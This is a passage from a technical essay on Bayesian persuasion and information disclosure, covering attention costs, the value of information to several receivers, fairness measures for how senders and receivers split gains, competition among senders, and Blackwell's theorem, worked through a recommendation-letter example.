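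With only two states, full disclosure is best for every decision problem, because the only thing to learn is which state holds. The receiver also chooses which distinctions to learn when there are three or more states. If the sender discloses everything, the receiver may learn distinctions the sender considers the wrong ones, and the sender can redirect the receiver's attention by withholding some information.

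The same authors solve an example in *Optimal Attention Management* (2020). A teacher prepares a student for an exam on which the answer to each question is true ($1$), false ($-1$) or uncertain ($0$). The student can answer with any number from $-1$ to $1$ and loses the squared distance from the correct answer. Attention costs the student $\kappa$ times the squared distance between prior and posterior, averaged over messages. In this model the student keeps two neighbouring messages apart only if

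$$(\text{difference in answers})^2 \;\ge\; \kappa \times (\text{distance between beliefs})^2$$

Suppose the three answers are equally likely and $\kappa = 0.6$. If the teacher reveals everything, telling a true question from an uncertain one changes the student's answer by 1. The squared distance between the two certain beliefs is 2, so the penalty for making the distinction is $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, which is more than the distinction is worth. The student learns which way questions lean but not how to recognise the uncertain ones. He treats half of the uncertain questions as probably true and half as probably false.

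Now suppose the teacher presents about one in fifteen of the true or false questions as uncertain. The "uncertain" message then no longer guarantees that a question is uncertain, its squared distance from "true" falls to about 1.67, and the cost falls to 1.0. At that cost, the student is just willing to keep all three messages apart.

| What the teacher provides | Mean squared error | Student's payoff net of attention cost | Recovered fraction | Realized fraction |
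|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.667 | −0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 0.222 | −0.356 | 1 | 0.67 |
| One definite answer in fifteen shown as uncertain | 0.045 | −0.396 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Full disclosure gives the highest recovered fraction, but the recovered fractions leave out the attention cost. The student who gets slightly less than full disclosure does much better on the exam.

The student is also worse off by his own reckoning, as the third column shows. In general, withholding of this kind can improve a receiver's decisions but never its payoff after subtracting the effort of attention. A receiver with the full information could always ignore whatever the teacher would have left out, so if it chooses not to, it must prefer its own selection. Whether the teacher is helping depends on whether the auditor thinks the student's effort should count, and an auditor who measures only decisions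 has assumed, as the teacher does, that it should not.

How much the teacher should withhold depends on the cost of attention, $\kappa$. The formulas in *Optimal Attention Management* imply that, with three equally likely answers, full disclosure is best up to $\kappa = 1/2$. From there to $\kappa = 6/7$, the teacher should present some definite answers as uncertain. Between 6/7 and 2, the teacher should instead present uncertain questions as true or false. At $\kappa = 1$, presenting every uncertain question as true lowers the error from 0.222 to 0.167. Above 2, the student learns nothing regardless of what the teacher does.

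Other models of attention lead to different conclusions about how much to disclose. UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* describes one in which a well-meaning sender gives a plain recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and full information only in the intermediate cases, so that the receiver attends more closely to those cases. In Dall'Ara (2024), *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, the receiver controls only the probability of reading the message. A more informative scheme makes the receiver more likely to read, so a sender who cared only about the quality of the receiver's decisions would have no reason to withhold information. The paper's senders are self-interested, and under certain conditions they reveal low states and lump the high ones together. Dall'Ara shows that such senders provide more information when attention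 takes a little effort than when it takes none.

The attention defence requires at least three states, a receiver who can choose which parts of a message to skip, and a cost of attention that is neither too low nor too high.

A sender can also exploit receivers with limited attention while disclosing everything. *Attention Manipulation* (2017) considers a firm that must disclose its product's hidden flaws, and finds that it may bury them in irrelevant information. The recovered fraction is still 1, because the disclosure contains everything a perfect reader needs. Only the realized fraction reflects the customers who give up reading.

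### Receivers who lose from knowing more

A single receiver can protect itself from a message by ignoring it, but this doesn't work if other people also hear the message and change what they do. Suppose two farmers each expect a harvest worth 100, but one of them will lose it, and each is equally likely to be the one. They own nothing else, and each values wealth $w$ at $\sqrt{w}$. As long as neither knows who will lose, both gain by agreeing to share the surviving harvest, which gives each of them 50 and a utility of $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$.

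If a forecaster names the loser before the farmers sign, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. One farmer gets $\sqrt{100} = 10$ and the other gets 0, so before the forecast each can expect only 5. The unlucky farmer gains nothing by ignoring the forecast, because the lucky one will no longer insure him.

In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, Hirshleifer (1971) concluded that, in perfect and costless markets, a whole community should pay nothing for everyone to learn at the same time which future state will occur.

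For the farmers, $V_1 - V_0 = 5 - 7.07 = -2.07$. Because the recovered fraction divides by this negative number, it rises as the farmers do worse. If the forecast is right only three times in four, the farmer predicted to have no harvest still has a 1/4 chance of one. At fair odds he can trade this chance for a certain 25, leaving the other farmer with 75. Their average utility is then $(\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{75})/2 \approx 6.83$, which is lower than the 7.07 they average without the forecast, yet the recovered fraction is $+0.12$. A perfect forecast is the worst for them and scores 1.

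The forecast does harm here because it arrives too late to save any of the harvest. If the farmer it names could rescue part of his crop, the warning would have some value to offset the lost insurance. In this example, the farmers would come out ahead only if he could rescue more than about 17 of the 100.

Bank regulators face a similar trade-off when they decide how much to publish about stress tests. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) shows that disclosure can destroy banks' opportunities to share risk, but that banks sometimes won't share risk without some disclosure. In the 2015 version of the paper, the best policy is to disclose nothing in normal times and part of the information in bad times.

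### A ceiling for several receivers

When receivers affect one another, the auditor needs a better ceiling than full disclosure. A natural choice is the best the receivers could get under any obedient scheme. With several receivers, the sender recommends an action to each, possibly in private, and each must find it best to comply when the others do. If $a_i$ is receiver $i$'s recommendation and $a_{-i}$ the recommendations to the others, obedience means that for every alternative $a_i'$

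$$\sum_{s,\,a_{-i}} P(s)\,\varphi(a_i, a_{-i} \mid s)\,\bigl[v_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - v_i(s, a_i', a_{-i})\bigr] \ge 0$$

Economists call a scheme that satisfies this a Bayes correlated equilibrium. The auditor can find the best one for the receivers by solving the sender's linear program under these constraints, with the receivers' total payoff as the objective.

With one receiver, the ceiling is $V_1$, because the best obedient scheme recommends the best action in each state. With several receivers, the ceiling is at least what they would get in an equilibrium without messages, because a sender can always recommend that equilibrium's actions in every state, so the denominator can't be negative. For the farmers, the ceiling equals their total utility without messages, because no division of 100 gives them more total utility than an equal one. The denominator is then 0, so the auditor should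 report the loss from the forecast in units of utility.

In other cases the ceiling lies above both silence and full disclosure. Suppose two drivers each choose between a main road, worth 0, and a shortcut that is open half the time. An open shortcut is worth 4 to a driver who takes it alone and 1 to each driver if both take it. A blocked shortcut is worth -4 to anyone who takes it. Without information, both drivers stay on the main road and get 0. If both are always told whether the shortcut is open, both take it when it is, since 1 is better than 0, and each averages 1/2.

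Now suppose an app picks one driver at random whenever the shortcut is open and privately sends only that driver there. The chosen driver gains 4. The other can't tell whether the shortcut is blocked or the app has sent someone else, and he does best to stay where he is because a blocked shortcut is twice as likely. Each driver averages 1, the most they could get. This app would score 2 measured against full disclosure, but it scores 1 measured against that maximum, and full disclosure scores 1/2.

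The ceiling depends on which messages the sender can send. If the app can only broadcast, both drivers hear the same message. The best broadcast announces "open" whenever the shortcut is open and also in a quarter of the cases when it is blocked. This leaves just enough doubt to keep the second driver on the main road, and the drivers average 3/4 each, provided they have some way to settle who takes the shortcut. An auditor who held a broadcasting app to the ceiling of 1 would fault it for missing a score it can't reach.

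The calculation also requires every receiver's payoffs in comparable units, and it assumes that all the receivers follow the recommendations. If they could settle into another equilibrium, the ceiling may be unreachable in practice.

### Could everybody be better off than under silence?

A high total can still leave somebody worse off. Doval and Smolin (2023), in *Persuasion and Welfare*, study who gains and who loses when an information policy affects a varied population. The people in their model aren't the receivers. They are the people whom a receiver judges, such as loan applicants or a shop's customers, and their welfare depends on what the receiver comes to believe about them. The people of one type $\theta$ get

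$$W(\theta) = \sum_m \varphi(m \mid \theta)\,w(\mu_m, \theta)$$

where $\mu_m$ is the receiver's posterior after message $m$ and $w$ is the welfare that this posterior brings them. The Bayes welfare set contains every combination of welfare levels, one per type, that some information policy can produce.

The set is convex because a sender can randomize between two policies. Its upper edge contains the policies that a planner would choose under some weighting of the types. For any such weighting, finding the planner's best policy is an ordinary persuasion problem with the planner as the sender.

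Doval and Smolin derive from this that a policy making every type strictly better off than silence exists if and only if silence is not optimal for any set of weights the planner could put on the types.

One of their examples is a marketplace that can tell a seller what type of customer it faces. Low types make up 60% of customers. A customer values the product at 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 for low types and 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5 for high types. If the marketplace discloses nothing, the seller charges 2. Under full disclosure, the seller charges low types 1 and high types 3. A third policy pools all low types with half of the high types and identifies the remaining high types. Low types then make up three quarters of the pool, and the seller is just willing to charge the pool 1.

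| Policy | High types' gain | Low types' gain | Seller's profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.12 |
| Full disclosure | 0 | 0.6 | 1.32 |
| Partial pooling | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.16 |

Partial pooling makes both types of customer better off than silence does, and the seller gains a little too. But the seller is the receiver here, and its recovered fraction is only $0.04/0.20 = 0.2$. An auditor who looked only at this fraction would correctly conclude that the marketplace was withholding most of what the seller could use, but would miss that the high types benefit from the withholding.

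In another example from Doval and Smolin, no disclosure policy improves on silence for everyone. Customers want a third party to stay as unsure as possible about their type, and 30% of them are type B. A customer's loss is the squared distance between 1/2 and the probability that the third party assigns to type B, so everyone's loss under silence is 0.04. Identifying some of the type A customers can raise that probability to 1/2 for the remaining customers. This removes the loss for type B but raises type A's average loss to about 0.14.

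The letter example shows how much the interests of receivers can differ from those of the people they judge. If students care only about getting hired, the Sender-optimal scheme is best for both strong and weak students but leaves the firm with nothing.

### When a shortfall counts against the sender

The direct test of whether withholding helps the receivers is to give the actual receivers the state in a plain, usable form and measure what they earn after they have had time to adapt. If they earn more, the sender was withholding something of value to them. In the letter example, the firm's payoff rises from 0 under Sender-optimal to 1/3 under full disclosure. The professor can't justify withholding by the firm's limited attention, because there are only two states, or by the effect on other receivers, because there is only one firm. He could say that he was protecting his weak students,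 but he would be helping them by making the firm worse off.

A shortfall doesn't prove that the sender profits from it. Cautious and Half-way leave the firm equally short, but the professor does worse under Cautious than under Open, and better under Half-way. A trained sender with a scheme like Cautious has more likely failed to learn than learned to exploit the receiver, so an auditor should worry about schemes like Half-way instead.

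If the receivers earn less under full disclosure, some withholding is justified, though not necessarily as much as the sender withholds. The teacher with $\kappa = 0.6$ needs to hide one definite answer in fifteen. If the teacher hid half of its definite answers, the student's mean squared error would be 0.333, compared with 0.222 under full disclosure.

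## What share of the gains does the sender keep?

Half-way and Cautious both give the firm 1/6, but the professor earns three times as much under Half-way. To compare the gains of the two sides, the auditor needs a starting point for the sender as well as the receiver. Let $U_0$ be the sender's expected payoff under silence, when the receiver takes its default action. Write $\Delta_S$ for the sender's payoff minus $U_0$, and $\Delta_R$ for the receiver's payoff minus $V_0$. Then

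$$\text{sender's share} = \frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta_S + \Delta_R}$$

An auditor has to measure the sender's gain and the receiver's gain with the same receiver, because combining the reward a sender actually collected with the surplus an ideal receiver could have gained gives a split that never happened.

In the letter example silence gives both sides 0, so the gains equal the payoffs.

| Scheme | Sender's gain | Receiver's gain | Joint gain | Sender's share |
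|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Open | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Half-way | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Sender-optimal | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Cautious | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

When the firm follows the recommendations, the professor's share is $(x + 2y)/2x$, or $1/2 + y/x$. It can't fall below 1/2, because the professor gets 1 from every hire and the firm gets at most 1. An even split is therefore the best division the firm can get here, and an auditor who didn't know that might mistake 1/2 for the middle of the range.

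The score for Cautious also follows from the formula. Halving $x$ when $y$ is 0 leaves the share at 1/2, although both sides gain only half as much as under Open. A professor who recommended one strong student in ten and no weak ones would still score 1/2.

### What the summed reward hides

Researchers who train several agents together often report the sum of the agents' rewards. For the letter, this sum is $2x/3$. It depends only on how many strong students the firm hires, because each weak student hired gives the professor 1 and the firm −1. The sum is 2/3 under Open, Half-way and Sender-optimal.

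The total doesn't show outright harm either. If the professor recommends everybody and a trusting firm hires them all, the professor earns 1, the firm loses 1/3, and the sum is again 2/3. A sender could move through all four of these schemes during training without changing the summed reward.

Unlike the share, the sum reflects the waste under Cautious. The auditor could calculate each side's gain from the sum and the share, but it would be simpler to report the two gains directly.

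### Three faults of the share

The share adds the sender's utility to the receiver's, so both must be in a common unit. Suppose the auditor counts each hire as worth 10 to the professor instead of 1. The share rises from 1/2 to 10/11 under Open and from 3/4 to 30/31 under Half-way. The order of the schemes doesn't change, because the share rises with the ratio $\Delta_S/\Delta_R$ and the new unit multiplies every ratio by ten. But a threshold such as "more than half" has no meaning unless the auditor can defend the exchange rate. The change of unit distorts the summed reward more than the share. In the new unit the summed reward is 3.7 for Open, 5.2 for Half-way and 6.7 for Sender-optimal, so it goes up as the firm's gain goes down.

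The share also breaks down when one side loses. For the trusting firm that hires everybody, it is $1/(2/3) = 3/2$. The sender can also lose. If two students in three were strong, the firm would hire everyone under silence, giving the professor 1 and the firm 1/3. Open would then lower the professor's payoff by 1/3 and raise the firm's by 1/3. The gains add up to 0, so the share is undefined, even though Open gives the firm the highest payoff it could get.

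Finally, the auditor has to know the sender's utility, which the measures in the last two sections didn't require. A developer has the training reward, but an outsider may not. Even the developer has to decide what to count as the sender's gain. Lin and colleagues' training objective includes a penalty for violating obedience, but nobody gains when the penalty is small. A marketplace might also train its sender on clicks while earning money from commissions.

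### Dividing each gain by its maximum

To avoid needing a common unit, the auditor can divide each side's gain by the largest gain that side could get from any scheme a rational receiver would follow. The result is the recovered fraction for the receiver and the fraction of the sender-optimal gain for the sender.

| Scheme | Sender's fraction | Receiver's fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 1/2 | 1 |
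| Half-way | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Sender-optimal | 1 | 0 |
| Cautious | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Changing either side's unit leaves these figures alone. They also separate Cautious from Open, because each side's maximum stays fixed when a scheme wastes part of the gains. (The sender's fraction under Half-way equals its share only because the professor's maximum happens to equal the joint gain.)

Comparing the two columns reintroduces a judgment. An auditor who treats 3/4 for the professor as more than 1/2 for the firm assumes that the professor's best outcome is worth as much to him as the firm's is to the firm. The fractions would not change even if letters mattered little to the professor and bad hires could bankrupt the firm. The sender's maximum also assumes a rational receiver. Against a firm that trusts every letter, the professor could earn 1, and his fraction under Half-way would be 1/2.

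Suppose the auditor considers a scheme fair when both sides get the same fraction of their maximum. With every strong student recommended, the professor's fraction is $1/2 + y$ and the firm's is $1 - 2y$. They are equal at $y = 1/6$, where each side gets two thirds of its maximum. A different rule that needs no common unit is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the two gains. Here the product is

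$$\frac{x + 2y}{3} \cdot \frac{x - 2y}{3} = \frac{x^2 - 4y^2}{9}$$

which is largest at $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. So the Nash solution chooses Open, while equal fractions would let the professor recommend one weak student in six. Getting rid of the unit hasn't settled what a fair division is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) raises two doubts about the Nash solution as a test of fairness. The solution takes the starting point as given, even when an injustice put one side there. A traveller who has just been burgled may have to sell her phone cheaply, and the solution treats her desperation as an ordinary fact about her. An auditor should likewise ask why the receiver knows so little under silence, since a platform may have withdrawn data that its sellers used to see. The entry also argues that fairness doesn't require efficiency. If two people should each get 50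 and both destroy 10 of their own, neither has treated the other unfairly. On this view Cautious is wasteful but as fair as Open.

### Mapping the attainable payoffs

An auditor can avoid choosing a fairness rule at first and ask which pairs of payoffs were possible at all. To find the upper edge of this set, replace the objective of the sender's linear program with a weighted sum:

$$\max_{\varphi}\ \lambda\,(\text{sender's payoff}) + (1 - \lambda)\,(\text{receiver's payoff}) \quad \text{subject to obedience}$$

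Then solve it for values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The constraints are the same each time. For the letter the objective becomes

$$\frac{x + 2(2\lambda - 1)\,y}{3}$$

Recommending every strong student is always optimal. When $\lambda$ is below 1/2, the coefficient of $y$ is negative and the solution is Open. When $\lambda$ is above 1/2, the solution is Sender-optimal, which recommends as many weak students as obedience allows. At 1/2, the objective is half the summed reward, and all the schemes from Open to Sender-optimal are tied.

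A sweep over $\lambda$ therefore finds the corners of the edge and misses Half-way. The auditor can find the points between two corners by maximizing the sender's payoff while requiring that the receiver get at least $r$. Setting $r = 1/6$ gives Half-way.

Negative weights trace the rest of the boundary. For the letter the whole set is a triangle:

```
firm's payoff

1/3 |                     o Open
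    |                /         \
1/6 |  Cautious o                   o Half-way
    |      /                             \
  0 | o Silent ------------------------------ o Sender-optimal

      0        1/6       1/3       1/2       2/3
                                      professor's payoff
```

The right-hand side, from Open to Sender-optimal, is the frontier, where neither party can gain without a loss to the other. Cautious lies on the opposite side. An auditor can measure how far a scheme falls short of the frontier by maximizing the receiver's payoff while keeping the sender's payoff at or above its current level. Under Cautious, the firm gets 1/6 but could get 1/3, and the professor's payoff would also rise to 1/3. Under Half-way, the firm couldn't get more without a loss to the professor.

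Economists have drawn a complete map of this kind for pricing. A seller who knows only the overall mix of customers charges everyone the same price. Suppose a platform that knows more sorts the customers into segments and tells the seller which segment each belongs to. The seller is then the receiver, and the segmentation is the signaling scheme. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, determined every pair of consumer surplus $u$ and profit $\pi$ that some segmentation can produce. With no production costs, the conditions are

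$$u \ge 0, \qquad \pi \ge \pi^*, \qquad u + \pi \le w^*$$

where $\pi^*$ is the profit from the best single price and $w^*$ is the total value of the good to all customers. Each bound is easy to explain. Customers don't buy at a loss, the seller can always ignore the segments, and nobody can share out more value than there is. The surprising part is that nothing else restricts the outcome, so every point of the triangle is attainable.

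Suppose, for example, that there are 18 customers, six of whom value the good at 1, six at 2 and six at 3. The best single price is 2, which earns the seller 24 and leaves the customers 6. The platform can sort them as follows:

| Segment | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Prices that are equally profitable | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1, 2 or 3 | 12 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 6 |
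| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

If the seller charges the lowest of these prices in each segment, everyone buys and the customers get 12; if it charges the highest, they get nothing. The seller earns 24 either way. In their working paper, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) show that a single segmentation can always produce the whole range of consumer surplus at $\pi = \pi^*$, depending on how the seller breaks ties.

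If the platform works on behalf of the customers, its gain over silence is $+6$ at the low prices and $-6$ at the high ones, while the seller's gain is 0. The sender's share is therefore $6/6 = 1$ at the low prices and $(-6)/(-6) = 1$ at the high ones, so the sender's best and worst outcomes get the same score. To tell them apart, the auditor has to plot the payoffs and observe what the receiver does at a tie.

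Kuwahara's *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (2026) corrects a related step in the 2015 paper, the claim that one segment per price is always enough to reproduce an outcome. The claim fails when two prices go with the same mix of customers, as happens when an indifferent seller chooses between them by coin toss. The surplus triangle result still holds, and attaching a recommended price to each segment fixes the faulty step. An auditor who groups messages by posterior alone could make the same mistake by merging two messages that lead to different actions.

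### Can a receiver that gains still be exploited?

The map shows which divisions were possible, but the auditor still has to decide which are unfair. Many people would say that a firm has nothing to complain about if it gains from the professor's letters. Philosophers call this idea the non-worseness claim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, dealing with someone can't be worse than not dealing with them if both sides benefit and consent, no third party suffers, and the stronger side had the right to stay away. Half-way seems to meet these conditions. If the professor may refuse to write letters at all, it is hard to see how he wrongs the firm by writing letters that earn it 1/6.

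The claim covers fewer senders than it may seem to. Under Sender-optimal the firm gains nothing, so the benefit isn't mutual. Some senders also have no right to stay silent. For example, a public agency that issues safety alerts owes people the warning, so if we compare its alerts with silence, we give it credit for doing part of its duty.

Ferguson (2024) gives a different defense of unequal dealings in *Exploitation's grounding problem*. He accepts that an unfair division is wrong unless something overrides that wrong, and argues that valid consent does. One of his arguments is that if the weaker party's interests were enough to give her a right to fair terms, they should also give her a right to a deal in the first place, because having no deal is even worse for her than having an unfair one. Yet most people think the stronger party may walk away. On his view, exploitation is wrongful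 only if the consent is invalid, and he examines whether fraud, pressure or coercion could make it so.

For a learned sender, the question therefore becomes what the receiver knew, rather than what share the sender keeps. A firm that understands Half-way and hires anyway has plausibly consented to the terms, but a firm that has never learned how often weak students get letters has not consented, even if it benefits. Training doesn't produce an announcement of the scheme, so the auditor can't assume informed consent.

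Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the non-worseness claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The standard example is a hiker lost in the desert who pays \$1,000 for a bottle of water. She is far better off with the water than without it, but the seller has taken unfair advantage of her. On this view, what matters is that she is worse off than she would have been in a fair sale.

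An exploiter doesn't always keep a large share of the gains. The encyclopedia gives a case where one does: an employer gains \$10 an hour from a worker who would accept \$2, pays \$3, and so keeps \$7 of the \$8 surplus. But if the hiker values her life at \$1 million, the surplus from the water is about \$1 million, and the seller gets only 0.1% of it. If a large share meant exploitation, the hiker would be exploiting the seller. This is a serious problem for any threshold on the sender's share, because when a receiver desperately needs information, the sender can charge an unfair price and still take only a small share of the gain.

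### What receivers would get from competing senders

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer's standard works better for the hiker's case. He proposed that a fair price is the one a competitive market would set if neither side could exploit the other's ignorance or special need. If other sellers were nearby, the water would cost a dollar or two.

His condition about ignorance fits a sender poorly, because all a sender can offer is information the receiver lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection, noting that information can be expensive to acquire and that teachers may fairly charge for what they know. An auditor can drop that condition but keep the idea of competition by asking what the receiver would get if several informed senders competed for its attention.

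In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) study a model in which at least two senders commit to schemes. The receiver sees the schemes, picks one sender and hears only that sender's message. The model also requires each sender to have some chance, however small, of wanting what the receiver wants, whatever the receiver's state and the other senders' interests. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the receiver learns enough to choose its best action in every state.

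In their example, a policy is equally likely to be good or bad. Each expert is unbiased with probability $q$ and otherwise wants the policy adopted whether it is good or bad. The table gives the policymaker's chance of deciding correctly when $q = 0.1$.

| Arrangement | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|
| One expert | 0.55 |
| Two experts, policymaker picks one | 1 |
| Two experts, policymaker hears both | about 0.6 in one equilibrium |

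The result comes from the experts' competition to be chosen. If the policymaker is about to choose a rival whose scheme hides something, an expert can copy that scheme and reveal slightly more, but only in cases where he turns out to agree with the policymaker. Both of them prefer the altered scheme, so the policymaker switches. The rival can respond in the same way, and the process can stop only at full disclosure. If the policymaker listens to both experts, they no longer have to compete, and the pressure to disclose mostly disappears.

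The result fails when $q = 0$. Two experts who are certain to want the same thing have no reason to offer a more informative scheme than each other, so both can use the scheme that a single biased expert would choose. For example, if two professors know the same student and are both certain to want him hired, the firm might get nothing, whereas it would get 1/3 if each professor had even a slight chance of sharing its interests.

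Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, replace this condition with one on the senders as a group. No sender needs to share the receiver's interests, but some weighted average of their utilities must come close to the receiver's utility. Formally, there must be non-negative weights $w_i$ that sum to one, and a constant $c$, such that for every state and action

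$$\Bigl|\ \sum_i w_i\,u_i(s,a) + c - v(s,a)\ \Bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

In their example, a doctor consults several AI models, each sponsored by a drug company. Every model favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drug. Only one company makes each drug, so the biases cancel when averaged.

If a perfectly aligned sender could get the receiver to take its best action, then in any equilibrium the receiver gets within $2\varepsilon$ of what that sender would give it. If one sender switched to the scheme that is ideal for the receiver, the receiver would make the same decisions whichever sender had switched. In equilibrium no sender gains by switching, so the weighted average of their utilities can't rise. That average tracks the receiver's utility to within $\varepsilon$, so the receiver couldn't gain more than $2\varepsilon$ from the switch. In a variant where the receiver tests all the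 senders and then deals only with the best one, Collina and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee without the assumption about what an aligned sender could convey.

In the letter example, suppose one adviser gains 3 when the firm hires a strong student and 1 when it hires a weak one, while another loses 1 and 3 respectively. The first always wants the student hired and the second never does, but their average payoff is $+1$ for a strong student and $-1$ for a weak one, which is the firm's payoff. This meets the condition, so the firm would get full disclosure in every equilibrium. Opposite biases alone wouldn't be enough. If one adviser earned 1 for every hire and the other 1 for every rejection, any average of their payoffs would be the same for strong and weak students.

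Collina and colleagues tested how easily a group of models meets the condition. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt that stood in for a human's values, and again under up to 100 rephrasings of that prompt. The best weighted average of the rephrasings' ratings matched the stand-in human substantially better than any single rephrasing did. Averaging had a similar advantage when they compared models' answers to opinion poll questions with real respondents' answers. The rephrasings are a favourable case because their errors are likely to go in different directions, which lets averaging cancel some of them. A bias that every sender shares, such as an interest in keeping users engaged, would remain in any average.

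With exact alignment, both theorems give the receiver its full-disclosure payoff when a sender can disclose everything. An auditor who accepts competition as the standard would then expect a recovered fraction of 1, and the professor would be entitled to the 1/3 he earns under Open. But if the auditor assumes rivals who all want every student hired, competition can leave the professor with the same 2/3 he would take as the only sender.

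## Can a scheme be called informative without saying who is listening?

The potential surplus, the recovered fraction and the sender's share all depend on the receiver's payoffs. An auditor who doesn't know those payoffs might still hope to show that one scheme is more informative than another. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out exactly when this is true for every receiver, whatever their payoffs.

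### Blackwell's theorem

Take two schemes, $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$, that send messages about the same states. Blackwell's theorem says that two conditions are equivalent:

- Every receiver that responds perfectly expects at least as much from $\varphi$ as from $\varphi'$, whatever its actions, payoffs and prior.
- $\varphi'$ is a garbling of $\varphi$.

To garble $\varphi$, someone who sees its message $m$ but not the state replaces $m$ with a message $n$, chosen with probability $M(m,n)$. The result is $\varphi'$ if, for every state $s$ and every message $n$,

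$$\varphi'(n \mid s) = \sum_m \varphi(m \mid s)\,M(m,n)$$

The replacement probabilities $M(m,n)$ must be the same in every state. When the two conditions hold, economists say that $\varphi$ dominates $\varphi'$ in the Blackwell order.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If $\varphi'$ is a garbling of $\varphi$, a receiver that gets $\varphi$'s messages can do the random replacement itself and then act as it would under $\varphi'$. This earns it the same payoff as $\varphi'$, so its best use of $\varphi$ can't earn less.

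For the other direction, we have to show that if $\varphi'$ is not a garbling of $\varphi$, some receiver strictly prefers $\varphi'$. The letter example shows how to find that receiver. Suppose a professor recommends strong students with probability $x$ and weak ones with probability $y$. An assistant then passes on each letter with probability $a$ and writes a letter for each student without one with probability $b$. The firm now sees letters with probabilities

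$$x' = ax + b(1-x), \qquad y' = ay + b(1-y)$$

As $a$ and $b$ vary between 0 and 1, the points $(x', y')$ fill a parallelogram with corners $(0,0)$, $(x,y)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1-x, 1-y)$. For Sender-optimal, where $(x,y) = (1, 1/2)$, the lower edge of the parallelogram is the line $y' = x'/2$. A garbling of Sender-optimal that recommends half of the strong students must therefore recommend at least a quarter of the weak ones. Cautious recommends half of the strong students and none of the weak ones, so it lies outside the parallelogram.

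The quantity $x' - 2y'$ is at most 0 for every garbling of Sender-optimal, but it is 1/2 for Cautious. Dividing it by 3 gives our original firm's payoff. The firm therefore prefers Cautious, because it earns 1/6 from the Cautious letters and can earn at most 0 from the Sender-optimal ones, however it uses them.

The same argument works in general. The garblings of a scheme form a convex set, so a flat surface separates the set from any scheme outside it. The coefficients of that surface, divided by the prior probabilities of the states, are the payoffs of a receiver that prefers the outside scheme.

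Although the first condition mentions every prior, Liang (2022) notes in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* that checking any single prior is enough if it gives every state a positive probability. Changing the prior has the same effect on the receiver's choices as rescaling its payoffs in each state, and the condition already covers all payoffs.

### Testing for a garbling

To test whether one scheme dominates another, the auditor looks for replacement probabilities that satisfy the equation above, are non-negative and sum to one for each original message. These conditions are all linear in the unknowns, so a linear program can check whether a solution exists, as Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) point out in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*.

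Half-way and Sender-optimal make a simple case. The rows below are strong and weak students, and the columns are "letter" and "no letter":

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a & 1-a \\ b & 1-b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row gives $a = 1$, so the assistant passes on every recommendation. The second row then gives $1/4 + 3b/4 = 1/2$, so $b = 1/3$. Sender-optimal is therefore Half-way with a third of its rejections turned into recommendations. Converting Sender-optimal back into Half-way would require $a = 1$ and $1/2 + b/2 = 1/4$, so $b = -1/2$, which is impossible because $b$ is a probability. Nobody can recover Half-way from the Sender-optimal letters, because the assistant can't tell which of the recommended students are weak.

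If no solution exists, the solver can usually return a list of numbers that proves it. Those numbers are the coefficients of a separating surface, so the auditor also learns the payoffs of a receiver that prefers the other scheme.

The posteriors offer a shortcut when there are few messages. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, shows that this works for a scheme with as many messages as there are states, provided that its posteriors are affinely independent, meaning that no belief is a weighted average of them in more than one way. Such a scheme dominates exactly those schemes whose posteriors are all mixtures of its own. With two states and two messages, the auditor only has to compare two intervals:

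| Scheme | Chance of a strong student without a letter | Chance of a strong student with a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 | 1 |
| Half-way | 0 | 2/3 |
| Sender-optimal | 0 | 1/2 |
| Cautious | 1/5 | 1 |

Open's interval contains all the others, and Half-way's contains Sender-optimal's. Cautious's interval neither contains nor lies inside Half-way's or Sender-optimal's, so the order does not rank it against either.

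The $1/3$ also follows from Liu's formula for the replacement probabilities. A Sender-optimal letter leaves a posterior of 1/2, which is three quarters of the 2/3 after a Half-way letter plus one quarter of the 0 after a Half-way rejection. So a quarter of the Sender-optimal letters must come from Half-way's rejections. Sender-optimal letters go to two thirds of the class, so that quarter is a sixth of the class. Half-way rejects half the class, so the assistant has to turn a third of the rejections into letters.

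### Threshold receivers

With two states, call them good and bad, the auditor can picture all possible receivers on a single scale. A threshold receiver chooses between acting and not acting. If it acts, it gets $1-t$ in the good state and $-t$ in the bad one, and if it doesn't act it gets 0. At a posterior of $p$ for the good state, acting is worth

$$p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$$

so the receiver acts when $p$ is at least $t$. The firm in the letter example has a threshold of 1/2, with payoffs twice as large.

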